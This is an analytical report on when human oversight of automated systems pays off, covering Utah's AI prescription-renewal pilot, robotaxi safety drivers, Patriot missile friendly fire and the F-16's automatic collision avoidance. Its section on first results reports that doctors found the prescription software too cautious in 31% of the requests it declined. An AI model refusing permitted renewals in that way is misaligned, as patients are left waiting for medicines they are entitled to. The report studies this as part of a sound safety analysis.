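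A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or old label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. The software checks a national prescription database and decides whether to renew for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances, and the company also excluded injectable drugs. Complicated or contradictory cases go to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any time.

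Even with these exclusions, the software can renew medicines that carry serious risks. The original list of 192 drugs ranges from vitamins to treatments for heart failure and includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. A wrong renewal of a blood thinner can lead to serious bleeding, and a missed one can lead to a stroke. Delays can therefore harm patients too, which is Doctronic's main argument for automation. Doctronic also points out in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient.

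Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check each renewal after the software has issued it. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. In this report's terms, the second and third stages are delegation with an audit. A prompt audit still has some value, because a doctor can phone a patient who has taken only a few of the wrong pills.

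Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) described a check of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, whereas the signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients in total. The agreement lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for moving to the next stage.

Its liability terms leave Doctronic open to lawsuits from patients and require it to cover any claims against the two state agencies. They don't require the company to carry insurance, so a badly injured patient might recover no more than a young company could pay, which in practice caps its liability. The licensing agency also agreed not to discipline a doctor who takes part "solely by being the named prescriber". Once review ends, a renewal could carry the name of a doctor who had never seen it, without even a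 nominal sign-off.

### The first results

The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When a reviewer wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. Doctors thought the software had been too cautious in 31% of the requests it declined to renew.

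About three months into the scheme, the state had received no reports of serious harm. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also notes that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

These results are encouraging, but the sample is small and Doctronic's own doctors supplied them. The state has since begun an independent review. The doctors also judged each case from the information the software had collected, so if a patient forgot to mention a new medicine and the software failed to find out about it, the doctors might miss the error too.

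Even on the favourable figures, errors don't have to cost much for review to pay for itself. If the 3% of renewals that neither doctor approved were errors, each review cost $10 and reviewers caught 80% of errors, review would save money once the average error cost more than about $420. Most wrong renewals would do little harm, but if one in 1,000 caused an injury that cost $1 million, those injuries alone would bring the average to $1,000, so a company that bore the whole loss would keep its doctors.

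### What 250 clean cases can show

The 250-patient sample is meant to show that the software is safe, but its size limits how much it can show. Statisticians call the earlier bound for a clean record, three divided by the number of cases, the rule of three. If each renewal independently has a probability *p* of containing a serious error, the chance of seeing no such errors in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible. For large *n*, this is about −ln(0.05) / *n*, or roughly 3/*n*, since −ln(0.05) is about 2.996.

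| Cases checked without a serious error | Highest plausible rate of serious errors |
|---|---|
| 250 (Doctronic's review before issue) | 1.2%, or 12 in 1,000 |
| 1,250 (adding the checks after issue) | 0.24%, or 2.4 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

A clean record over 250 patients would therefore be compatible with a serious error rate of up to 1.2%. The true rate could be far lower, but the sample is too small to show it. The doctors' checks are also imperfect, which raises the upper bound. It would be 1.5% if they caught 80% of serious errors, and about 13% if they caught only 9.3%, the share that Huang and colleagues' model implied for one clinician reading X-rays.

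A larger problem is that the pooled sample would include few patients on blood thinners. Only five of the 192 drugs are blood thinners or similar drugs that prevent clots, so if patients were spread evenly across the list, six or seven of the first 250 would be taking one. The rule of three is too rough for so few cases, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 35% on the error rate after seven renewals without an error. A good record with blood-pressure tablets is little evidence of how the software handles blood thinners, unless it makes the same kinds of mistake with both. A sample of 250 in each drug class, as in Hooper Lundy's account, would at least bound the error rate in every class at 1.2% if no errors were found.

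The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more of the requests it had been too cautious about, which make up about 9% of all requests. The error rate on those requests could be higher, and the earlier version's record would not put an upper limit on it, because that version did not approve them.

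### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the scheme immediately. They feared that software would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The board had learned of the scheme only after it went live. Officials refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That addressed the concern for the current stage, but the plan's purpose is to remove that review.

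Other critics object to autonomous renewal itself. ICT&health's Dutch report *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor* describes arguments from Harvard Law School researchers and commentators in the New England Journal of Medicine that a renewal is still a clinical decision, which may depend on recent laboratory results. They would limit autonomous AI to clearly defined, low-risk situations. The Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

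The state has since given doctors more say. It set up a working group with the board and, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November, dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian report from October, said the scheme was still at the stage where a doctor approves every renewal. The delay may be due to caution or slow enrolment.

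### Two ways of deciding when to stop checking

EASA compared one-pilot cruising with the two-pilot practice it would replace, and asked what would do each part of the missing pilot's job. Counting flights without incidents would have been a poor substitute for that analysis. Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation in pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million, but didn't specify whether that was per flight or per hour. Showing that a rate is that low would take about three million flights or hours without a single event. Driverless-car developers can at least try to build a record that large, but an airline can't do so without first putting passengers at risk.

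Utah's agreement relies more on a count of patients, which sets the length of the first stage, although officials told the board that the software must also show consistent safety before moving to the next. Matching doctors' decisions is also a different standard from being as safe as doctors, since two doctors may disagree over a harmless question or miss the same serious problem. A fair comparison would need the rate at which ordinary renewals harm patients, including those who run out of medicine while they wait.

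The amount of checking varies with the stakes, though not by much. In October 2026 Utah let another company, Nolla Health, use software to prescribe eight acne creams and gels. Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 afterwards. Even if doctors find no errors in the first 100, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, which may be tolerable when the likeliest harm is irritated skin. Doctronic's sample is two and a half times that size, but a mistake with a blood thinner can do thousands of times as much harm.

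The savings differ too. A dermatologist's appointment typically costs $150 to $300, while Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, so the pressure to remove the doctor is strong. In aviation the projected savings were uncertain, which made it easier to refuse to remove the co-pilot. The cause of a plane crash is also far easier to trace than the cause of one patient's bleed, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to reward caution less when harm is hard to trace.

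In both cases, the company asked to remove people and a public body set the terms, so neither shows a company choosing to keep people because mistakes are serious. Utah's newer agreements require two other companies to get written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. One of these companies plans to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions.

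## Robotaxis: taking out the safety driver

Robotaxi companies have already removed the human check, a step that Europe's aviation regulator postponed and Utah has only scheduled. In several American cities, their cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, although a mistake can kill someone within seconds. Most of these companies began with a safety driver, an employee who sits in a self-driving car and takes over when something goes wrong.

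### What the driver does and what remains afterwards

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a fatal Uber crash, describes the safety driver's job. Uber's operators had to watch the road and the system, keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake, note anything unusual and take control in an emergency. Like the second pilot in a cockpit, a safety driver can't approve each action before it takes effect, but may notice an error in time to correct it.

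After removing the safety driver, the company still has remote assistance. If the software can't resolve a situation, such as a blocked lane, it sends a query to a worker in an office, who answers it or suggests a route. The car usually keeps steering and braking itself. This is cheap because one worker can serve many cars, but the worker helps mainly when the software flags a problem. If the software doesn't recognize that a move is dangerous, it sends no query.

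Some companies may give remote staff more control than this. Electrek noted that a photograph of Tesla's robotaxi control room showed steering wheels, which suggests that staff there can drive the cars.

### The cost per mile

A safety driver who earns $25 an hour in a car that averages 15 miles an hour costs about $1.67 a mile. The wage is an assumption and leaves out benefits and training. For comparison, the United States has recently recorded roughly 1.25 road deaths for every 100 million miles of driving, and the Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13.5 million, so the expected loss from road deaths is about $0.17 a mile.

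At that death rate, the chance of a fatal error on any given mile is one in 80 million. Even if the driver prevents every death, the review threshold is $1.67 × 80 million, or about $133 million. The official value of a life is about a tenth of that. A potentially lethal decision can therefore fall below the threshold because a death is so unlikely.

The result is similar when the miles are added up. Waymo, the market leader, drove about 50 million driverless miles between April and June 2026. At the average death rate, driving that far would cause about 0.6 deaths, a loss of about $8 million at the official value of a life. Safety drivers for those miles would cost about $83 million.

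The result is more sensitive to speed, because a driver's hourly wage buys more miles in a faster car.

| Average speed | Driver's cost per mile | Deaths per 100 million miles at which the driver pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | $1.67 | 12.3 |
| 30 mph | $0.83 | 6.2 |
| 60 mph | $0.42 | 3.1 |

Counting only deaths, the software would have to be about ten times as deadly as the average American driver for a perfect safety driver to be worth the wage in a city, and about two and a half times as deadly on a freeway. Counting injuries too strengthens the case for a safety driver, but probably not enough to justify the wage. Human drivers have about 3.9 injury crashes per million miles in the areas where Waymo operates, so the average injury crash would have to cost about $380,000 to make up the difference at 15 mph, and most injuries are minor.

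This arithmetic applies to a system known to be about as safe as a human driver. A new system might be far worse, and its developer can't easily find out. By the rule of three, a company's cars would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people no more often than average. Until the company has some evidence of how safe its cars are, it has good reason to keep paying the safety driver.

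### Uber cuts its crews

Uber's self-driving unit at first put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other logged unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 the company gave both jobs to one person, after installing a tablet that made logging easier. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it put more test cars on the road. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people.

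On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk. The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it. Uber's engineers had blocked emergency braking in that situation, leaving the operator to act, and had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

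The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the crash, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and stop. The investigators gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor oversight of its operators, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

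A second person in the car might have seen the danger or discouraged the operator from watching television. Research that the NTSB reviewed found that people are very poor at monitoring automation and detect failures less often when failures are rare. The threshold therefore rises as a system improves, both because the system makes fewer errors and because the driver catches a smaller share of them. Uber's cameras could have shown supervisors that operators were using phones, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Uber still knew about the problem before the crash, because it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018.

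Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, a week before Arizona's governor suspended its testing there. It resumed in Pittsburgh nine months later with two people in each car, a camera system that sounded an alert if the driver looked away, and a top speed of 25 mph. This supports the stakes argument to some extent, since Uber brought people back without being ordered to. But it did so only after someone had died, and while federal investigators were examining its work.

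The cost calculation also supported keeping the second operator. At 15 mph, an extra operator who prevents one death every 8 million miles is worth the wage. Uber's cars had driven only a few million miles in autonomous mode by March 2018, with one death. A single death can't establish a rate, but that record was a poor basis for cutting the crew. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reported that Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said Uber "did not make safety the top priority".

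### Cruise stops, then drives on

By 2023 Cruise was running taxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. On 2 October that year, a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it pulled towards the side of the road. She survived with severe injuries.

Few human drivers could have avoided the first impact, but a person in the driver's seat would probably have realised that someone was under the car and not moved it. Pulling over is usually safe after a collision, but the software lacked the information that would have made it obviously wrong here, and staying still for a minute would have had almost no downside.

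Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It considered the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020. By September 2026 it had more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 American cities, and its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The company publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers, and its detailed comparison covers 220.6 million miles in five urban areas up to March 2026.

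| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 156 | about 863 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 66 | about 371 | 82% (77% to 86%) |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 50 | 94% (83% to 99%) |

The counts in the table follow from the rates and mileage that Waymo gives. The intervals use the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, and treat the human rate as exact. If Waymo's cars had a true average of 8.8 serious crashes over that distance, they would have three or fewer about 2.5% of the time, and if the average were 0.6, they would have three or more about 2.5% of the time. Dividing these averages by the 50 crashes expected at the human rate gives a rate between about 1% and 17% of the human one.

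Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police reports and mileage in the same counties. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, and counts crashes no matter who caused them. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. It makes no such adjustment for serious crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. But if Waymo can't get the police report on a crash in time, it marks the severity as unknown, so the count of three could be too low. Two more serious crashes would reduce the 94% to about 90%.

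The choice of comparison is more controversial. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who object that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so the results may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Smith and Wansley's *Regulating Robotaxis* puts the average age of American vehicles at over twelve years and suggests that moving trips into newer ordinary cars could by itself improve safety. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with existing traffic shows how they affect safety now. That is the relevant comparison for someone crossing the street, but it doesn't show that the software drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

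According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that safety dashboards built on totals can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures. However, an independent study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the overall result. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower. In Austin, though, its overall crash rate was 4% higher than the human one, according to Clubic.

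There is much less evidence on deaths. At the national rate, only three or four deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, too few for a useful comparison. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, and the company did not appear to be at fault in any. In the most recent, in Dallas, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

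These comparisons are between driverless cars and ordinary motorists, but a company deciding whether to keep its safety drivers needs to know how many of the remaining crashes they would prevent. Safety drivers for 220.6 million miles would have cost about $368 million at $1.67 a mile. If they had prevented every injury crash, that would have been about $2.4 million per injury crash, or $123 million per serious crash. They would have prevented far fewer. In Los Angeles County, 82 of the 186 Waymo crashes reported in 2026 by early October happened while the Waymo was stopped. On city streets, the results so far justify Waymo's decision to remove the driver.

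### Mistakes outside the crash figures

Crash rates miss dangerous mistakes that happen not to hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles after some of them passed school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A safety driver would easily have seen a stopped school bus. Because the cars all run much the same software, a flaw in one is probably in the rest. The company can correct it in every car with one update, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of drivers.

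The same month, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymos stopped in the streets. Waymo said afterwards that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that so many requests came in at once that answers were slow. Remote assistance is cheap because cars seldom need help at the same time, so it is least reliable in an emergency that affects the whole city. Stopping is usually safer than carrying on, but a stopped car can block an ambulance.

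Waymo had more trouble on freeways, which its published crash comparison leaves out. In May 2026 it suspended freeway rides because its cars had driven into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles to correct the problem. Also in May, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. On 5 November three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reported that another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars the next day while they were deliberately slowing traffic.

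Neither incident injured anyone, but on 11 November the DMV barred driverless Waymos from all California freeways, judging them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. CBS News reported that the company was restricting freeway service in its other markets too, and would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

These events partly support the stakes argument. Waymo voluntarily withdrew from freeways in May, before anyone had been hurt, and paid for a recall. But its cars made the same kind of mistake again after the company took corrective action, and the regulator then took over the decision. Waymo's good record on city streets was weak evidence about its safety on freeways, where construction workers stand close to fast traffic. Freeways are also where putting a person back in the car is cheapest, at around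 42 cents a mile.

### Tesla removes its monitors

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the employee sat behind the wheel (Levin, 2026, *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years*). On 22 January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides in Austin without a safety monitor (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin*). In a post quoted by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that a few unmonitored cars would operate alongside the monitored ones and that their share would grow.

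Hurd (2026) reports in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’* that, at first, other cars carrying monitors followed the unmonitored ones. A second car with its own crew costs more than one employee in the passenger seat, so Tesla can't have been saving on labour at that stage. It may have been testing its cars cautiously, or it may have wanted to announce a driverless service before it had one it trusted.

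By August, Tesla seems to have removed the monitors from its cars in Austin. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* reported that a crowdsourced tracker had recorded 170 rides there over two weeks, in 54 cars, and that all of them were unsupervised. Tesla still limited its hours. When it moved closing time from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. in the autumn, its chief executive, Elon Musk, explained that the cars needed to get better at avoiding pets in the dark.

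Tesla therefore began with easier conditions and expanded in steps, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. It is much less clear whether measured errors fell before each step. The tracker's 170 rides show that the monitors had left, but they are far too few to show that the cars were safe without monitors. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

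### Did the safer companies win?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare these four companies and find that market success has been "strongly correlated with safety". They describe Waymo as cautious and open about its record, Cruise and Tesla as more aggressive, and Uber's unit as notoriously lax. Waymo leads the market, Cruise has closed and Uber had to sell its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of this difference. They cite Cruise's loss of its licence as a major reason it fell behind, and leave open how Tesla will fare.

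The Cruise case is good evidence for a causal link, because the suspension came within weeks of the collision and the driverless service stopped at once. The other cases are harder to interpret. Uber sold its unit in December 2020, while it was cutting costs after the pandemic had badly damaged its main business. General Motors attributed its withdrawal from Cruise to the time and money it would need to expand, and to growing competition. Argo AI, a developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022 without any comparable safety scandal, so caution was not enough to keep a company going.

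Funding could also explain both safety and success. Waymo grew out of a Google project that began in 2009, and its parent could pay for years of slow testing before much revenue came in. The miles it drove improved its software. Smith and Wansley also expect economies of scale and network effects to concentrate the robotaxi market in a few firms, which would help an early leader whether or not it was the safest. Four companies are too few to separate these explanations.

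Even if safety decided the outcome, that doesn't mean the market rewarded human review. Herzberg died in a car that had a safety driver, and Waymo built its lead by taking drivers out. Waymo seems to stand out for how much evidence it collected before doing so, at least on city streets. Regulators also seem to have mattered more than the "small but helpful role" that Narayanan and Kapoor give them. The same regulator took away Cruise's permits and barred Waymo from freeways.

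### Who pays for a death

A pedestrian has no contract with a robotaxi company and can't choose a safer one, so her death is an externalised cost unless the law makes the company pay. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within days, on undisclosed terms. An Arizona prosecutor later found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide, as Smart Cities Dive reported. The operator, whose job was to catch the machine's errors, eventually pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received probation.

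When nobody is in the driver's seat, an injured person's claim is more likely to go straight to the company. Robotaxi operators have no special liability cap like the one for nuclear plants, and a subsidiary of Alphabet can pay much more than most drivers. Smith and Wansley note that states such as California set higher insurance minimums for developers of automated vehicles than for ordinary motorists. But federal law bars a victim's family from using an NTSB report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so the family has to prove much of the case again.

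Compensation for deaths alone would give a company little reason to keep a safety driver. If each death cost it $5 million, the expected cost at the average human death rate would be about six cents a mile. Even a safety driver who prevented every death would be worth $1.67 a mile only if the cars, without one, were about 27 times as deadly as the average human driver.

Losing permission to operate can cost far more. If a company expected a fatal mistake to cost it $1 billion in suspended service and lost business, the expected loss at the average human death rate would be $12.50 a mile. Keeping the driver would then save money until the cars were about seven and a half times safer than human drivers on average. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise by the time it withdrew, so $1 billion is a plausible assumption where a regulator is willing to suspend a permit.

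## Missile defence and collision avoidance: machines that act because people are too slow

Robotaxi companies remove safety drivers mainly to save money. Armed forces and airlines also let machines overrule people or act without them, but they do so because a person may not be able to decide in time. An air defence crew can have a minute to judge whether a radar track is a missile, and a fighter pilot diving at the ground can have less than a second to react. A late decision may do as much harm as a wrong one, so higher stakes can strengthen the case for letting a machine decide.

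### Adding delay to the review threshold

The earlier threshold compared the reviewer's cost, *c*, with the errors a reviewer prevents, *e* × *d* × *L*. Now let *q* be the probability that the machine's proposal is right but the reviewer approves it too late, and let *M* be the loss when that happens. Review pays only if

*c* + *q* × *M* < *e* × *d* × *L*.

If a late decision costs as much as a wrong one, *M* equals *L* and the condition becomes

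*c* < (*e* × *d* − *q*) × *L*.

The threshold rises as *q* approaches *e* × *d*. Once *q* reaches *e* × *d*, no loss is large enough to justify review. The table uses the earlier figures of $10 per review, a 1% error rate and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors.

| Correct proposals that the reviewer approves too late | Review threshold |
|---|---|
| None | $1,250 |
| 0.2% of decisions | about $1,670 |
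| 0.5% | about $3,330 |
| 0.7% | $10,000 |
| 0.8% or more | No loss is large enough |

If the reviewer is too late in 2% of decisions, review prevents eight wrong decisions and causes 20 late ones in every 1,000. The organisation then loses $610 per decision by reviewing if each wrong or late decision costs $50,000, and about $60,000 if each costs $5 million.

The result also depends on what the machine does when nobody answers. If it waits for approval, a slow reviewer blocks correct decisions, whereas if it acts unless someone vetoes it, a slow reviewer blocks no correct decisions (*q* falls to zero) but catches fewer errors (*d* falls).

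### How a Patriot battery decides

Patriot is a ground-based US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies each object the radar tracks by characteristics such as flight profile and whether the object answers an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal. Friendly aircraft reply to this signal automatically with a code.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on air defence, describes the Patriot missile system's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot can't fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, although the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there,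 but Patriot operates in crowded airspace, where it can easily confuse one object with another.

When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War because crews had to intercept Iraqi ballistic missiles. Hawley considers that process too complex and too short for a person to control each step. Lecture slides on Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list flight times of six to seven minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and three to four minutes for another. The crew has less time than that, since the radar must first find the missile.

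The slides also estimate that failing to launch could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken launch at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. Thousands of deaths is a worst case. In 1991, a missile killed 28 Americans at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a software fault kept a Patriot battery from tracking it (The Register, 2004). Even if a missed missile would kill 28 people and a mistaken launch would kill a crew of two, firing at once saves lives on average when the chance that the track is a missile is above about 7%.

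That chance depends on the traffic as well as the software. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. If Patriot had misclassified one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would have raised about 41 false alarms and nine real ones. Firing at every alarm would then have saved lives on balance only if the average missile killed more than about nine people. Crews could also wait a few more seconds for better information before deciding whether to fire.

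### Two friendly aircraft

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

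Several failures had to coincide. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit showed no sign of it. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that might have identified the aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery had only a relayed link to headquarters and a poor picture of the airspace. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq possessed.

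The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. FlightGlobal reported that they were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had helped to intercept a real missile the day before. The inquiry found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also concluded that if the crew had held fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A person made the decision to launch but lacked the training and information to challenge the computer, so the approval was close to a formality.

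The crew's incentives also favoured firing. If the track had been a missile, they might have died by waiting, whereas a mistaken shot would kill strangers in the aircraft. The delay term is therefore incomplete when the person deciding bears *M* and someone else bears *L*.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to add a human check. They kept Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley explains that this safeguard failed in April, when electromagnetic interference created a false missile track and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare to fire, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F/A-18.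 The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, The Register reported.

The second look gave the officer a real veto, but it also meant that the same command both prepared a launcher and permitted it to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. As in the Uber case, the person overseeing the machine received part of the blame.

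### What the inquiries changed

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. All nine engagements of real missiles succeeded or probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. The board also reported a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy one. It blamed poor friend-or-foe identification (IFF), a problem that exercises had revealed for years, along with weak connections between air defence systems and largely automatic operation suited to heavy missile attacks. It recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control.

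The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, or two out of 11. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Even a rate of 18% would not be enough to show that human review is worthwhile. If operators could catch half of those errors, they would prevent nine mistaken shots per 100 engagements. But if missing a missile were ten times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, review would do more harm than good once it made crews fire too late in about one engagement in 100.

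The immediate response was much stricter than the board's later advice. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for this, so the order in effect stopped Patriot from defending against them. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have done. As of 2017 the Air Force still held authority over Patriot shots.

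The Army later added oversight to the firing process and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. Hawley welcomed these changes, but said that the Army hadn't lengthened training much and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for tracking aircraft had "atrophied". This gives some support to Catalini and colleagues' claim that automation weakens people's checking skills, although the Army's choice of training may have mattered more than the automation.

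General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Giving operators more time to act would help less than it seems if they start without knowing what is in the sky.

### The fighter that pulls itself up

A system that takes the controls from F-16 fighter pilots has a much better record. Flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, the page on the system by its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Pilots can crash this way when hard turns drain blood from their brains, or when they become disoriented or fixate on a target.

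Engineers first tried to keep the pilot in charge by giving the F-16 six successive warning systems, but none changed the accident rate, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and conscious pilots found the early systems so annoying that they ignored them or switched them off.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service in late 2014, compares the aircraft's position with a digital terrain map. Skoog's NASA briefing *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (2009) explains how the system predicts a collision. The software reduces the ground ahead to a profile of its highest points, then repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, including a short delay, a roll to level the wings, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity and a climb. When that path is about to touch the profile,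 the autopilot flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

The engineers measured danger in time rather than height, because a given height leaves far less time in a steep, fast dive. In tests, pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from the point where recovery becomes impossible. The engineers therefore set the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By then, a pilot who was going to pull up would normally have done so. The pilot keeps full control while a human decision can help, and the machine takes over when *q* is close to one.

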